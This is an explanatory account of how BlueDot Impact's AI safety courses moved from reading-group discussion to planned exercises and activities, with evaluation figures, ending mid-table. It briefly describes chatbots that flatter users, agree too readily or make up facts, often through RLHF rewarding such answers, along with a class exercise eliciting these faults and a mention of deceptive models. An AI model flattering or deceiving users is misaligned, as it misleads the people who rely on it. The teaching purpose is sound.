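# How BlueDot Impact added exercises and group activities to its AI safety courses

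## From reading group to planned sessions

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses on AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, began running the courses in 2021 under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.) The name later became AI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot Impact took over the courses when it was founded in 2022. It had trained 12,000 people by December 2026, according to the page for *AGI Strategy*, its usual starting course.

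Participants belong to a cohort of about five to eight people with one facilitator, who leads the conversation. The cohort meets regularly in sessions, which are usually weekly video calls. Before each session, participants work through the core resources (the readings and videos everyone should finish) and do exercises, which are written or practical tasks they complete alone. A session activity is a timed task the cohort does together during the call.

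In the first courses, sessions were mostly conversations about the week's readings. By 2024, sessions followed a written plan with a time for each step, and some steps depended on exercises participants had done beforehand. The courses continued to include readings throughout.

### The reading group and the first curriculum

The courses grew out of an AI safety reading group in Cambridge, England, run by Jamie Bernardi, who later co-founded BlueDot. Members read a paper or a blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and stopped coming, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. It was unclear whether the group assumed any knowledge of machine learning. The group was also the only regular AI safety activity in the city, so beginners had no alternative.

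Studying alone was hardly easier. In 2020 the usual advice to a beginner was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical work, or to talk to the researchers themselves. The forum had no reading order and gave amateurs no way to tell important posts from poorly thought-out ones. Talking to researchers took up their time and favored people who did not mind asking an expert basic questions.

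In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), discussed the situation with Dewi Erwan, another future co-founder of BlueDot. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it from January to March 2021, in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger led the other. The organisers hoped these ten would facilitate later rounds.

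Erwan then opened applications online, expecting about 50, and received more than 250. The programme ran in the summer of 2021 with 168 participants and 28 facilitators. The organisers ranked participants by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career stage, then grouped those of similar rank, which avoided the reading group's mix of beginners and experts. Each week for seven weeks, cohorts of about five people read for roughly two hours and then met for an hour and a half. An optional four-week project followed. Facilitators had a guide with discussion prompts for every week and could attend a one-hour workshop to practise handling difficult discussions.

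The summer programme already had exercises. They were mostly longer questions for participants to think about during or after the readings.

### What participants complained about in 2021

The survey after the summer programme shows little evidence that participants were tired of reading or of loosely structured discussion. The 83 people who answered gave the discussions an average of 7.8 out of 10 and the readings 7.5. Many valued the weekly meeting because it made them do the reading. A few complained about the choice of readings, which they found too "philosophical" or abstract, and wanted more about current machine learning systems.

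The exercises scored lowest in the survey, at 5.7. Most participants either did not find them useful or did not do them, which they said was because facilitators never asked about them. Nothing in the session depended on the exercises, so busy participants could skip them unnoticed. A minority found them very helpful.

Some participants were also uneasy about the discussions. Some ran out of things to say after an hour or were tired, while others would happily have talked for many hours. One suggestion was to push people to form explicit positions and work out from first principles why somebody might hold a given view. About 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing. Those who did not mentioned knowing less than their peers, being more junior, having no strong opinion on the week's topic, or a language barrier. Half of the participants never filled in the survey, and those whose cohorts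 had dwindled (a few to almost nothing) were probably less likely to answer, so dissatisfaction may have been higher than the survey showed.

Meanwhile, several facilitators had started to improvise. One approach was to give the cohort about ten minutes at the start to read the prompts, write their own and vote on which to discuss. Others kept a shared document for questions and comments, or asked a participant to summarise the week's readings and chair the conversation. The organisers planned to recommend a shared document in the next round, so that people could write down their confusions before the meeting.

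### From 2022 to the 2024 courses

The next round, from January to March 2022, kept the same basic format. Groups of four to six people met for an hour and a half each week to discuss the readings and exercises. For each week, Ngo's curriculum gave them a summary of the key ideas, core and optional readings, a choice of two exercises, and a set of discussion prompts. An optional introductory week on machine learning replaced the small-group discussion with a lecture and live group exercises. Ngo offered the 2022 curriculum to people reading independently and to those taking what he called a "discussion-based course". The course thus had exercises and prompts two years before the 2024 redesign, but a participant could still get through it by reading and talking.

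The people who had run these rounds founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to work only on courses. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact listed what the team had done over the preceding months, starting with working with "pedagogy experts to make discussion sessions more engaging" and then formalising how it designed courses. When it advertised the next alignment course, which ran from February to April 2023, it told applicants that they would "engage in activities and discussions" in their sessions and asked for about four hours a week.

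Reading time stayed about the same between the 2022 and 2023 courses. The core readings of the 2022 course took between 80 minutes and a little over two hours in most weeks, according to the estimates printed beside the texts. The outline of BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* lists between 80 minutes and two hours of resources for each of the seven main topics, along with exercises.

In early 2023, the course was on a static web page. According to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, the team did not know whether participants finished the resources before a session, and it did not track attendance. During that year, it built a website where participants could tick off what they had read, redesigned the alignment course, and created new courses on AI governance and on pandemics. It says it used findings from the science of learning for all three courses.

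The redesigned alignment course first ran in March 2024. Adam Jones (2024), who worked on it at BlueDot, wrote in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that by "curriculum" the team meant resources, exercises and discussion activities together. He also reported that participants rated most of the readings highly. Facilitators worked from BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, which they copied into a shared file for their cohort just before each meeting. Its instructions for participants were to spend two to three hours on the resources and exercises beforehand. It also included a sentence that addressed the 2021 complaint: "Your exercise responses will be used in the session."

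The first topical session in the plan lasts 110 minutes. It opens with 15 minutes on questions from the readings. Participants write down their questions for five minutes, read each other's for two and discuss them for eight. Some facilitators had improvised something similar three years earlier. The rest of the session consists of a 30-minute activity that uses the week's exercises, a break, a 45-minute role-play and a wrap-up. The session still includes open conversation, with 49 minutes of whole-group discussion. Participants spend about half an hour reading prompts and writing alone.

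The first plans were too full, and some participants felt rushed. Jones reports that the team deleted many of the less important parts of activities to leave more time for unstructured discussion. The team also reminded facilitators that the timings were guidelines. BlueDot had moved partly back towards open discussion within a single run of the course, which suggests that the team saw planned tasks and free discussion as competing for time more than as rival methods.

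The format settled over the following months. The introductory machine learning week had resources and exercises but no session of its own, and participants kept confusing it with the icebreaker meeting. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explain that the team dropped that week and moved its essential content into the first week, so that for every session participants would read the resources, complete the exercises and then do the group activities. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* followed the same pattern in 2024, with two to three hours of readings and independent exercises before a two-hour live session. In *What is writing to learn?*, a guide to one kind of written exercise, Bernardi and Jones (2024) advised people in a hurry to draft at least a few bullet points, because the live activities would often draw on them.

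This design addresses what participants said in the 2021 survey, though it is unclear whether the survey led directly to it. In 2021, participants could skip the exercise and lose nothing in the discussion, but in 2024 someone who skipped it might have nothing to contribute to an activity.

### Bernardi's reasons

Somebody who was thinking of starting a more advanced alignment course planned two meetings a week, one to discuss the readings and one for participants to try out their own ideas on each other. Bernardi replied that open discussion sometimes turned out to be less valuable. In both meetings, he would choose a few specific prompts or try to help people reach a conclusion on some question. He added that trying it was the only way to know for sure.

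Bernardi offered this only as one course designer's experience, but it fits a problem from 2021, when some participants had nothing to say. A person with no strong opinion on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) may stay silent if the facilitator asks what everyone thought of the paper, but can probably say something if asked to decide, in five minutes and in writing, whether the paper's method would catch a model that deceives its users.

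Bernardi's other reason was that a course should teach skills. In his advice to people building courses in young fields, he recommended learning activities "that get students using the skills you want them to learn". The designer first has to know what those skills are, and learning objectives set them out by stating what a participant should be able to do at the end of a unit. Bernardi advised setting clear objectives for each class and telling participants how each resource relates to them. An objective such as "understand scalable oversight" does little to help a designer choose readings or activities. A more specific one, such as "Explain two proposals for supervising an AI system on tasks that people cannot easily check, and say where each might fail", implies what participants should read and what they might do in the session.

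Bernardi pointed to Bloom's taxonomy as a way to judge how demanding an objective should be. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published this classification of learning goals in 1956. The version most teachers now use has six levels, which run from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. A unit might cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A participant who can list the steps is remembering, and one who can say why the judgements are needed is understanding. Predicting how the method would behave on a new task is applying, and tracing a failure back to one of the steps is analysing. Deciding whether the method is good enough for a powerful system is evaluating, and proposing an improvement is creating.

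Bernardi used the taxonomy to work out what level of complexity learners are ready for. A cohort that cannot yet explain a method will not be able to argue usefully about whether it is sufficient. The taxonomy also shows what reading alone may leave out, since people can read someone else's evaluation without having to make their own. The 2024 session plans contain objectives of this sort. In one activity, participants teach each other about cases of AI systems that went wrong, and the objective is for them to be able to explain from memory what the system was meant to do, what it did, and which type of misalignment was involved.

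Bernardi also wanted participants to get feedback, preferably from an expert, on their exercises and on the ideas they share in class. He warned that people taking online courses easily skip whatever looks optional, such as the exercises, even when the designer considers it important.

### The format in late 2026

The courses have since become shorter and the cohorts somewhat larger, but the weekly pattern is still recognisable. People on the AGI Strategy course do three hours of reading and writing, then join around eight peers and a facilitator for two hours on Zoom. They can take the five units over five weeks or five consecutive days. The Technical AI Safety course requires two to three hours of preparation before a two-hour call, and runs over six weeks or six days. Participants still prepare at home, unlike in courses where they read during the meeting.

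Both pages describe the call as a meeting "to discuss the content". Neither page's description of the weekly work uses the word "activities", which BlueDot used to describe its sessions in 2023 and 2024. The change may reflect advertising style, and it is hard to tell from the wording how closely facilitators now keep to timed plans.

BlueDot also lets other groups share and adapt its resource lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) gives this permission and includes a model advertisement that tells students to do the readings and exercises beforehand. AI Safety Montréal has taken up the offer and is running its own course on the AGI Strategy curriculum from 23 November to 21 December 2026. Its 10 to 12 participants do each unit's readings and exercises before Monday and then meet in person for three hours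 of discussion. The organisers say on their *AGI Strategy course* page that they choose applicants partly on whether they will keep up with the readings.

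## How the exercises and activities work

BlueDot Impact's session plans for the March 2024 alignment course list the prompts and the number of minutes for every step of a session. For the June 2024 course, BlueDot revised the plans but kept the main types of activity.

### Preparing for a session

Participants start with the core resources. For the week on reinforcement learning from human feedback, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* lists four, with an estimated total time of two hours and 20 minutes. Participants in 2024 said the time estimates were often too low for technical texts.

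Participants do the exercises after the reading. In a writing-to-learn exercise, BlueDot proposes a topic, and participants write their conclusion and the reasoning behind it. This makes them recall what they already know about the topic and read the week's resources more critically. Bernardi and Jones say that 30 to 60 minutes is usually enough and that the text should be half a page to two pages long. It does not have to be correct or polished. Bernardi and Jones expect participants to reach only a shallow conclusion in that time, and perhaps to feel that they have not researched the question enough. Those who want to continue can ask whether someone they know agrees, research a narrower question that came up, or tidy the draft and publish it.

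In other exercises, each participant researches a single case. Before the second session of the March 2024 course, each participant chose an AI system that had gone wrong and worked out what type of failure it was. Before the fourth session, each studied one proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check. Participants later taught these topics to each other.

BlueDot added comprehension questions to every week of the learning phase in June 2024, and participants marked their own answers. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that people received them well, including some who had wanted graded quizzes. Participants can check an answer about how a method works against a model answer. In writing-to-learn exercises, they write a page of reasoning about whether the method is good enough, which is harder to mark themselves.

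The June course also had optional technical exercises for three of the sessions, including the one on human feedback. Some participants still wanted more coding, and BlueDot added a few more exercises afterwards.

In both rounds, exercise answers often disappeared or were cut short when participants saved them on the course website. One person in the March round reported losing a lot of work. By October 2024, Jones believed the team had fixed this.

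### Think-pair-share

Sessions open with participants' questions about the readings, then move on to an activity. The most common is think-pair-share, in which people think alone, compare answers with one other person and report to the group. Each person types in their own row of a table in a shared Google Doc.

Before the first topical session in March 2024, participants wrote at home about how AI would affect their own jobs and studied a case in which a complex software system failed. In the session, they considered a future in which AI systems do most jobs or support most government decisions, and had to say which parts of their case might apply to those systems. They wrote for five minutes, using both exercises as evidence. For the next nine minutes, they read a partner's answer in a separate video room and looked for differences between their views. The whole cohort then talked for 12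 minutes, and each person spent the last three minutes writing down one takeaway.

Facilitators can also use the format to test memory. In the interpretability session, participants spent five minutes summarising, without looking at the readings, what they remembered about circuits (groups of connected neurons that together do a recognisable job, such as detecting a dog's head). They then answered questions about circuits with a partner.

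Pairs work less well when neither person knows the answer. Some participants raised this problem about very technical topics in interviews that BlueDot Impact (2024) held during the June course. In the March plans, BlueDot had already warned facilitators that these topics confused people, and suggested visiting the pairs to help and, if necessary, combining people into groups of three. But a facilitator can visit only one room at a time, so a pair could still spend most of its nine minutes agreeing on a mistake. The facilitator could correct it later, during the discussion with the whole cohort.

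Participants in small cohorts wanted more group discussion, while those in larger ones wanted more time in pairs. Jones says BlueDot responded by telling facilitators more explicitly that they could change the length of each step.

A couple of people on the June course thought the sessions became repetitive towards the end because they reused the same structures. BlueDot decided not to change anything just for variety, because few people had complained and it believed that think-pair-share and teach-swap-explain taught the concepts very well. Repetition also saves time in a timed session, since the facilitator has less to explain when people already know the steps.

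### Teach-swap-explain

In teach-swap-explain, participants research different topics at home, teach them to each other in pairs, and then explain what they have just learned to the group. The March 2024 plans call it "peer explanation". The session on AI systems that had gone wrong shows how it works:

1. Participants write the name of their case in a shared table, and the facilitator pairs people who studied different cases.
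2. One partner teaches for seven minutes without looking at notes. The other asks questions until they understand the case well enough to explain it from memory.
3. The facilitator sends a message to all the rooms, and the partners swap roles for another seven minutes.
4. Back in the group, the facilitator picks a learner, who explains the partner's case. The partner says whether the summary is accurate and adds anything important. The group discusses the case briefly, and then another learner takes a turn.

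The group stage lasts 21 minutes, enough for two to four learners. The facilitator may choose these learners at random, so everyone has a reason to listen carefully. Participants also have a reason to do the exercise, since a partner is relying on them for an explanation. People who liked the activity often mentioned this accountability and the chance to research something nobody else in the cohort had.

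Jones reports that the activity sometimes went badly when people had not done the exercise thoroughly. This was the main complaint, and it stems from the same dependence on a partner. In a think-pair-share, a participant whose partner is poorly prepared can still discuss their own answer, but in teach-swap-explain that participant spends seven minutes learning very little and may then have to explain it to the group.

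One person interviewed about the June course disliked the activity for this reason and because people in the cohort sometimes chose the same case. They had not coordinated in their Slack channel. The table at the start of the activity showed who had studied what, but by then it was too late to choose another case. Facilitators now divide the topics a week in advance.

The 2026 courses offer choices that suit this approach. The outline that accompanies BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists four options for studying a threat in depth in the AGI Strategy course: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. They take from 45 minutes to an hour and 25 minutes, so if a cohort shares them out, some members get nearly twice as much work as others. The Technical AI Safety course avoids this in its unit on how companies test for safety,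 where the options on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each take an hour.

### Agree/disagree votes

Voting activities need no research beforehand, and BlueDot encouraged participants to follow their gut response. Participants read a list of statements, take five minutes to mark where they stand on each, and then spend ten minutes with a partner finding out which beliefs led them to vote differently. The statements in the second session of the March 2024 course included "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and a prediction that transformative AI would arrive within 15 years. The facilitator could add statements based on questions participants raised at the start of the session.

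Too often in the lead cohorts, two participants had voted the same way on everything and had little to discuss. BlueDot reviewed some of the cohorts' recordings and tried different statements during the week, but Jones still thought afterwards that the statements needed to be more controversial. Participants agreed partly because people who apply for a course on AI alignment are likely to share some views about AI.

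In the sixth session, participants voted on whether various policies would reduce the risks from AI over the next 15 years. The policies included security standards for American AI companies, a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as GPT-4, and immigration rules to attract machine learning engineers from Russia to the United States. Some participants on the June course and one facilitator said the discussions in the governance session had focused too much on the United States or had led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor.

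Jones also compared the questions that facilitators asked when a cohort evaluated proposals. Asking how participants could improve a proposal seemed to lead to better discussions than asking only why it might fail, or whether it was good or bad. BlueDot formed this impression from running the sessions and did not test the questions on matched groups. Asking for improvements may work better because people have to find a weakness before they can fix it, so the question prompts criticism and also gives the group something to discuss next.

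The March session on supervising AI systems already used a question of this kind. Participants had read about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. They spent four minutes listing ways to make it more reliable, such as letting the judge ask clarifying questions. Then, in pairs, they chose the best ideas and discussed how to test them and when they might fail.

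### Role-play and hands-on activities

BlueDot added three less conventional activities in March 2024, and most participants found them engaging.

The first topical session ended with a 45-minute role-play. In the scenario, a company has built an AI system that can do many remote jobs at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and will release it in 24 hours. The system usually does what people want, but users can still get around its safeguards. Nobody outside the company knows except the cohort, which has to decide what to do. Participants thought alone for eight minutes and planned together for 12. The facilitator then told them that they had warned world leaders, who took the warning seriously but could not stop the release, and that North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to use it to cause harm. The leaders wanted advice, and the group had another 17 minutes to prepare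 it.

Some participants doubted that the scenario was realistic. BlueDot changed parts of it and gave facilitators more guidance on answering questions about it. Jones says these changes only partly addressed the criticism. Some doubt is probably unavoidable when a few people on a video call have to advise world leaders in the scenario.

In the session on human feedback, participants try to get a public chatbot to show a known weakness, such as making up facts or agreeing too readily with the user. They work alone for seven minutes and write down what they tried. Before the March course, BlueDot tried to reproduce each weakness on its list in ChatGPT 3.5 and succeeded with all but two. The team has to repeat this check as models change, because participants learn little from looking for a fault that developers have already fixed.

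The interpretability session includes an activity on features, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic had published a web page of thousands of features its researchers had found in a small language model, with the text that activated each one most strongly. Participants browsed random features for seven minutes and looked for one that was particularly interesting or that Anthropic seemed to have misinterpreted. The facilitator then put some of their choices on screen for the group.

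The web page confused participants at first. They had only seven minutes for the task, so even brief confusion would have used up much of that time. BlueDot added guidance advising them to look at the most strongly activating text first and not to use the search function, and it changed the order of some activities. Most of the confusion then disappeared.

### An example from March 2024

The third session of the March 2024 course was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty for changing the language model too much.

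For the exercise, participants planned how to use RLHF to build an assistant that writes in Wikipedia's style. A reasonable plan might be to have experienced Wikipedia editors compare pairs of answers, train a reward model on their choices, and use it to train the assistant. Participants also read about constitutional AI, a related method in which a model judges answers using written principles, so that developers need less human feedback.

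| Time | What the cohort did |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Wrote questions about the readings (5 minutes), read each other's (3) and discussed them (12) |
| 0:20–0:50 | Recapped constitutional AI (4), summarised their own RLHF plans from memory (4), improved them in pairs (10), discussed them as a group (10) and wrote a takeaway (2) |
| 0:50–0:55 | Took a break |
| 0:55–1:35 | Chose a problem with RLHF and guessed its cause (7), explained it to a partner (7), looked for solutions with a new partner (7), tried to reproduce a problem in a chatbot (7) and discussed the results (10) |
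| 1:35–1:50 | Wrote down takeaways and feedback (5) and discussed the session (5) |

The exercise became useful in the second step, when BlueDot asked the pairs what they would do without experts who knew Wikipedia's style guide, which is about 50,000 words long. They first had to find a solution that used only people, such as giving each person one chapter and asking them to compare the answers on that chapter alone. Then they considered how constitutional AI could help, perhaps by giving a model the guide and having it compare the answers. Someone who had skipped the exercise could have followed this conversation but wouldn't have had their own plan to improve.

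After the break, participants chose from a list of ten problems. One was that chatbots tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. A participant might guess that people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so the model learns to agree. BlueDot also asked whether each problem was a case of outer misalignment, in which developers reward the wrong thing, or inner misalignment, in which the model learns a different goal from the one they rewarded. If the participant's guess is right, the agreeable chatbot is an example of outer misalignment. The participant then worked with a new partner to look for a way to reduce the problem, and finally tried to get a real chatbot to show one of the problems they had discussed.

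In this session, the cohort spent 24 minutes in pairs and 37 minutes in whole-group discussion, compared with 49 minutes of whole-group discussion in the first topical session. Participants spent most of the remaining time reading, writing and testing alone. The steps were short, and several depended on the one before, so a cohort that fell behind had to cut something or rush.

Each of the first six topical sessions ended with the same wrap-up, in which participants wrote down what they had found most useful, anything they planned to do as a result, and feedback for the facilitator and BlueDot. The team used comments from these documents to revise its plans, sometimes while the course was still running.

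RLHF takes up less preparation time in BlueDot Impact's 2026 Technical AI Safety course. Unit 2 has 35 minutes of core resources on it, followed by exercises, and the original constitutional AI paper is now optional.

### The facilitator's part

Written plans still leave a lot to the facilitator. BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?* describes two weeks of training for facilitators of its eight-week courses. Each week includes two hours of independent study and a two-hour group discussion. The training covers how to lead a session and does not teach AI safety. Facilitators receive a step-by-step guide for every unit and may adapt it.

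Chris Strahle, a medical doctor who facilitates biosecurity courses, described one way to do the job in a guide for new facilitators that BlueDot Impact published in August 2026. Several of Strahle's habits address the problems participants reported in 2024.

Strahle has the cohort divide the options at the end of the previous session so that people don't choose the same topic. Two days before the session, Strahle sends a reminder about the readings and exercises and asks everyone which option they are preparing. This gives people time to switch if two have chosen the same one.

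Strahle also writes answers to the session's exercises in advance and improves them afterwards. A facilitator who has worked through a question can challenge participants' answers more constructively. Participants on the June 2024 course sometimes found that their peers could not resolve their confusion and that the facilitator was the most useful person to ask.

Before the call, participants add what they have learned and their open questions to the shared document. They spend the first few minutes of the call silently reading and commenting on each other's notes. The 2024 sessions opened in a similar way, but here participants do most of the writing beforehand, which leaves more of the call for conversation. Strahle uses timers but lets a good discussion run on. When somebody has spoken for one or two minutes, Strahle raises a virtual hand to signal that they should finish within two sentences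 or 30 seconds.

The strictest of these rules is that anyone who cannot prepare for a session should move to another one that week. Strahle expects participants to have read the main resources and spent at least 15 to 30 minutes on the exercises, so that they can explain their topic to a partner, from notes if necessary. Bernardi and Jones recommended about twice as long for a writing-to-learn exercise.

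Strahle used to let unprepared participants stay as silent listeners and stressed that they should come prepared to the next session. They still disrupted the session and often came unprepared again. Strahle now asks, after the silent reading at the start, whether anyone is unprepared. Strahle kindly asks those participants to reschedule and to send a message about what got in the way and whether BlueDot could change anything to help.

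The rule protects partners in activities such as teach-swap-explain, and it is workable because BlueDot lets people join a different cohort for a single week. But some participants who switched cohorts in 2024 felt less connected to the new group and were more hesitant to offer answers. The rule may be hardest on people with unpredictable jobs or family duties, who can fall behind even when they are just as interested in the course. Strahle presents it as a personal default based on experience with particular cohorts, and tells participants at the first session that they can adjust any rules that aren't working together as a group.

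## What BlueDot's evaluation data show

BlueDot judges its courses mostly by attendance, projects, ratings of the readings, surveys and interviews. Its most detailed figures cover the alignment courses that began in March and June 2024, which both used the new exercises and activities. Jones compared these courses with the early 2023 alignment course, the last one before the redesign.

All three courses began with a learning phase, in which cohorts discussed a new topic each week. A project phase of several weeks followed. In the 2024 courses, a project could be anything relevant to AI safety, such as an experiment, an explainer or a policy analysis.

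### Attendance and projects

| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the final learning session | 44% (estimate) | 74% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Share of submissions rated high-quality | no figure | 42% | 56% |
| High-quality projects per 100 participants | no figure | 15 | 28 |

Jones reported the attendance and submission figures for the first two courses in July 2024, and added the June figures and the quality ratings in October. The last row combines the two above it. Out of every 100 people on the March course, 36 submitted a project, and 42% of those projects, or about 15, were rated high-quality. On the June course, 50 submitted one, and 56% of those, or 28, were rated high-quality. If the share of high-quality projects had stayed at 42%, the extra submissions alone would have raised the number from 15 to 21, so the increase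 came about equally from more projects and from higher ratings.

*Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* defines a high-quality project as novel, well-communicated work that should be useful to other people and is directly relevant to AI safety (Jones, 2024). This is a demanding standard for beginners who have a few weeks to complete a project.

Attendance in the learning phase fell slightly between the two 2024 courses, by four or seven percentage points depending on which review's March figure is used. The June review gives March attendance as 71% at "session 8", while the March review gives 74% at session 7, the last learning session. The 71% cannot refer to session 8 of the March course, which was the first project session and had only 54% attendance. Jones probably meant the last learning session of each course, which was the eighth in June, and may have recounted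 the March figure. Neither review explains the difference.

Jones thinks attendance fell because the June course had an extra week. The extra week probably explains only part of the drop, since attendance fell just one point, from 75% to 74%, in the last week of the March learning phase.

Attendance in the March course fell far more when the projects began. It dropped by 20 percentage points in a single week and was down to 39% by the final project session. A few of the absent participants were still working but preferred to meet their facilitator one-to-one or spend the time on their project.

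The 2023 column is the least reliable. BlueDot was not yet tracking attendance, so the 44% is a best guess from patchy reports. Jones (2024) writes in a companion review, *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, that BlueDot has no attendance data from an earlier alignment course to compare with. The oldest course with confirmed data is the October 2023 pandemics course, where 62% attended the final learning session and 25% submitted a project. Attendance in March 2024 was 12 points higher than in that course, compared with 30 points higher than the 44% estimate. But the pandemics course had a different subject and audience, and BlueDot had already used research on learning to design it.

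The 2023 projects were also a different kind of task. BlueDot Impact says they were more about career planning than research, and calls that project phase "totally unstructured and not helpful". Organising the projects properly could be enough to explain why the submission rate had doubled by March 2024.

### Ratings and survey answers

Participants on the March 2024 course could rate each resource out of five on the course website. The core resources averaged 4.35 across 6,118 ratings, and 91% of them scored above 4. Videos scored slightly higher than texts. The very low ratings came about equally from people who found a resource too easy and people who found it too hard, which Jones took as a sign that the level was about right.

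These are the most precise numbers in the March review, but they cover only the readings. Jones gives no average score for the exercises or activities. In 2021, participants scored the exercises well below the readings, and without a comparable score for 2024, it is impossible to say how much of that gap the redesign closed.

BlueDot sent its end-of-course survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who dropped out early. It asked what they had found most valuable and what "wasn't great". People mentioned the resources and exercises in 63% of responses and the group discussions in 50%. They also mentioned other participants (24%), facilitators (20%) and the chance to complete a project (15%). People wrote whatever came to mind, so the half who didn't praise the discussions did not necessarily dislike them.

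The 63% is harder to interpret because it combines resources and exercises in one category. Jones illustrates it with a comment about the reading lists. Someone who loved the readings and ignored every exercise would count towards this figure, as would someone who learned mainly from the exercises.

The most common complaint, in 16% of responses, was about faults in the course website. The site had lost exercise answers, so many participants stopped trusting it and kept their answers in private files. Jones could not see much of what they wrote and had to rely on general comments. BlueDot therefore had no reliable count of how many people did each exercise, and could not check whether those who did them went on to attend more or produce better projects.

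### What participants remembered

In September 2024, BlueDot Impact interviewed people on the June course and asked them to explain RLHF, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. Most explained it accurately but vaguely. They knew that developers use people's judgements to steer a model, and why this can go wrong, for example when people prefer answers that flatter them or that look right but are false.

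Few could explain the detailed steps by which the judgements change the model, though some mentioned the reward model or the reinforcement learning step.

Remembering the gist of RLHF after two months is a respectable result for people with busy jobs. But it is difficult to credit this to the exercises, because BlueDot did not ask the same question before the course, and some people may already have known roughly how RLHF works. Some participants said they were recalling a diagram in the resources. If the June cohorts recalled and improved their own RLHF plans in the session, as the March cohorts had, that practice was not enough for most people to remember the steps.

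The sample was also skewed towards committed participants. BlueDot invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied, so every interviewee had completed the learning phase. Almost all had finished the required readings each week. The results therefore leave out anyone who left because the exercises took too long or because they disliked the sessions.

The interviews are more useful for understanding how participants thought they were learning. Participants said that writing things down clarified their ideas, and that having to discuss a text made them realise they had understood less of it than they thought. One compared the course to learning a language, where the resources were vocabulary lists and the exercises and sessions were practice in using the words. Most had asked AI models to explain difficult papers, and sometimes they found out only in the session that an explanation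 was wrong, a mistake they might not have caught if they had studied alone.

### Knowledge and skills

After the June course, Jones judged that participants had picked up knowledge of the field "very well", based on the interviews, the comprehension questions, the projects and what some facilitators said. Jones thought BlueDot was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job on motivation and skills.

The problem with motivation was that some participants had not grasped how serious the catastrophic risks might be, or had misunderstood which work BlueDot considered important. Jones blamed this partly on the second session's unclear learning objectives.

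Jones looked at three skills:

- **Critical thinking.** The discussions helped somewhat but did not train it very directly. Jones thought that deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on a specific weakness with feedback, could help a lot.
- **Written communication.** The projects were slightly better written than in March, despite a new template and more guidance.
- **Research taste, or telling good research ideas from bad ones.** Most people went from "poor" to "okay".

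Bernardi had argued for activities partly so that students would practise the skills a course is meant to teach. By BlueDot's own account, the redesigned course did best at conveying knowledge, which readings can also do, and less well at developing those skills. This assessment is subjective, and Jones had no comparable one from before the redesign. Skills might have been even weaker with open discussion. A dozen or so weekly meetings may also be too few to change how somebody reasons or writes.

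### Why the figures changed

BlueDot did not run a control group with the same readings but open discussion instead of the new tasks. The effect of the exercises and activities therefore has to be inferred from courses that also differed in many other ways.

Between early 2023 and March 2024, BlueDot changed the readings, exercises, session plans and website together. It also automated the system for joining another cohort when people could not make their usual time. Participants on the March course made 1,052 such requests, and some of those participants would otherwise have missed the session. BlueDot also started automatically removing people who missed two sessions in a row, although a software fault removed some people by mistake and Jones saw no obvious benefit. If BlueDot excluded the people it removed from the total, the attendance percentage would have risen without anyone attending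 more.

BlueDot offered project grants of £50 to £2,000, with a median of £200, for costs such as computing time. Most applicants said that without a grant they would have done a much smaller project or none. Two of the prize-winning projects had grants.

For an exercise before the seventh session of the March course, participants had to think of project ideas. Jones believes that this exercise and earlier information about the projects improved attendance in the project phase.

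The difference between March and June is even weaker evidence about the new format, because both courses used it. The June course had more exercises, but attendance in the learning phase did not improve. The gains came in the project phase. In March BlueDot moved people into new cohorts for that phase, and facilitators complained that this broke up groups that had bonded. In June participants stayed with the same people. They also had templates for the proposal and the write-up, examples of good projects, and regular check-ins where they set goals. Jones thinks these changes probably explain the better attendance in the project phase, but is uncertain which of them mattered.

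Some of the rise in quality from 42% to 56% may also be due to a change in who graded the projects. For the June course, BlueDot advertised for judges and gave them a short work test, whereas it had previously relied on its own staff, facilitators and contacts.

The results also depend on who took part. On the March course, 27% of PhD students submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. Professionals missed an average of 1.8 scheduled sessions, and undergraduates missed 3.2. BlueDot changed its application form and advertising for the June course, so it may have accepted different kinds of people. Jones also found that the strongest applicants on paper were no more likely than others to be highly engaged, and only slightly more likely to produce a high-quality project (14% against 12%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). This suggests that BlueDot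 could not easily use application scores to correct for differences in the mix of participants.

### A randomised test of project feedback

BlueDot Impact ran one randomized experiment on the June course. Participants submitted proposals at the start of the project phase. The central team had time to comment on only about half of them, so it chose which ones at random. BlueDot published the results in October 2024.

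The team gave feedback on 41 proposals and none on 40 others. It commented on the planning documents and suggested ways to narrow the projects or make them more original or useful. All participants still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator. Judges later scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality, with research quality counting double.

| | Feedback from the team | No feedback from the team |
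|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
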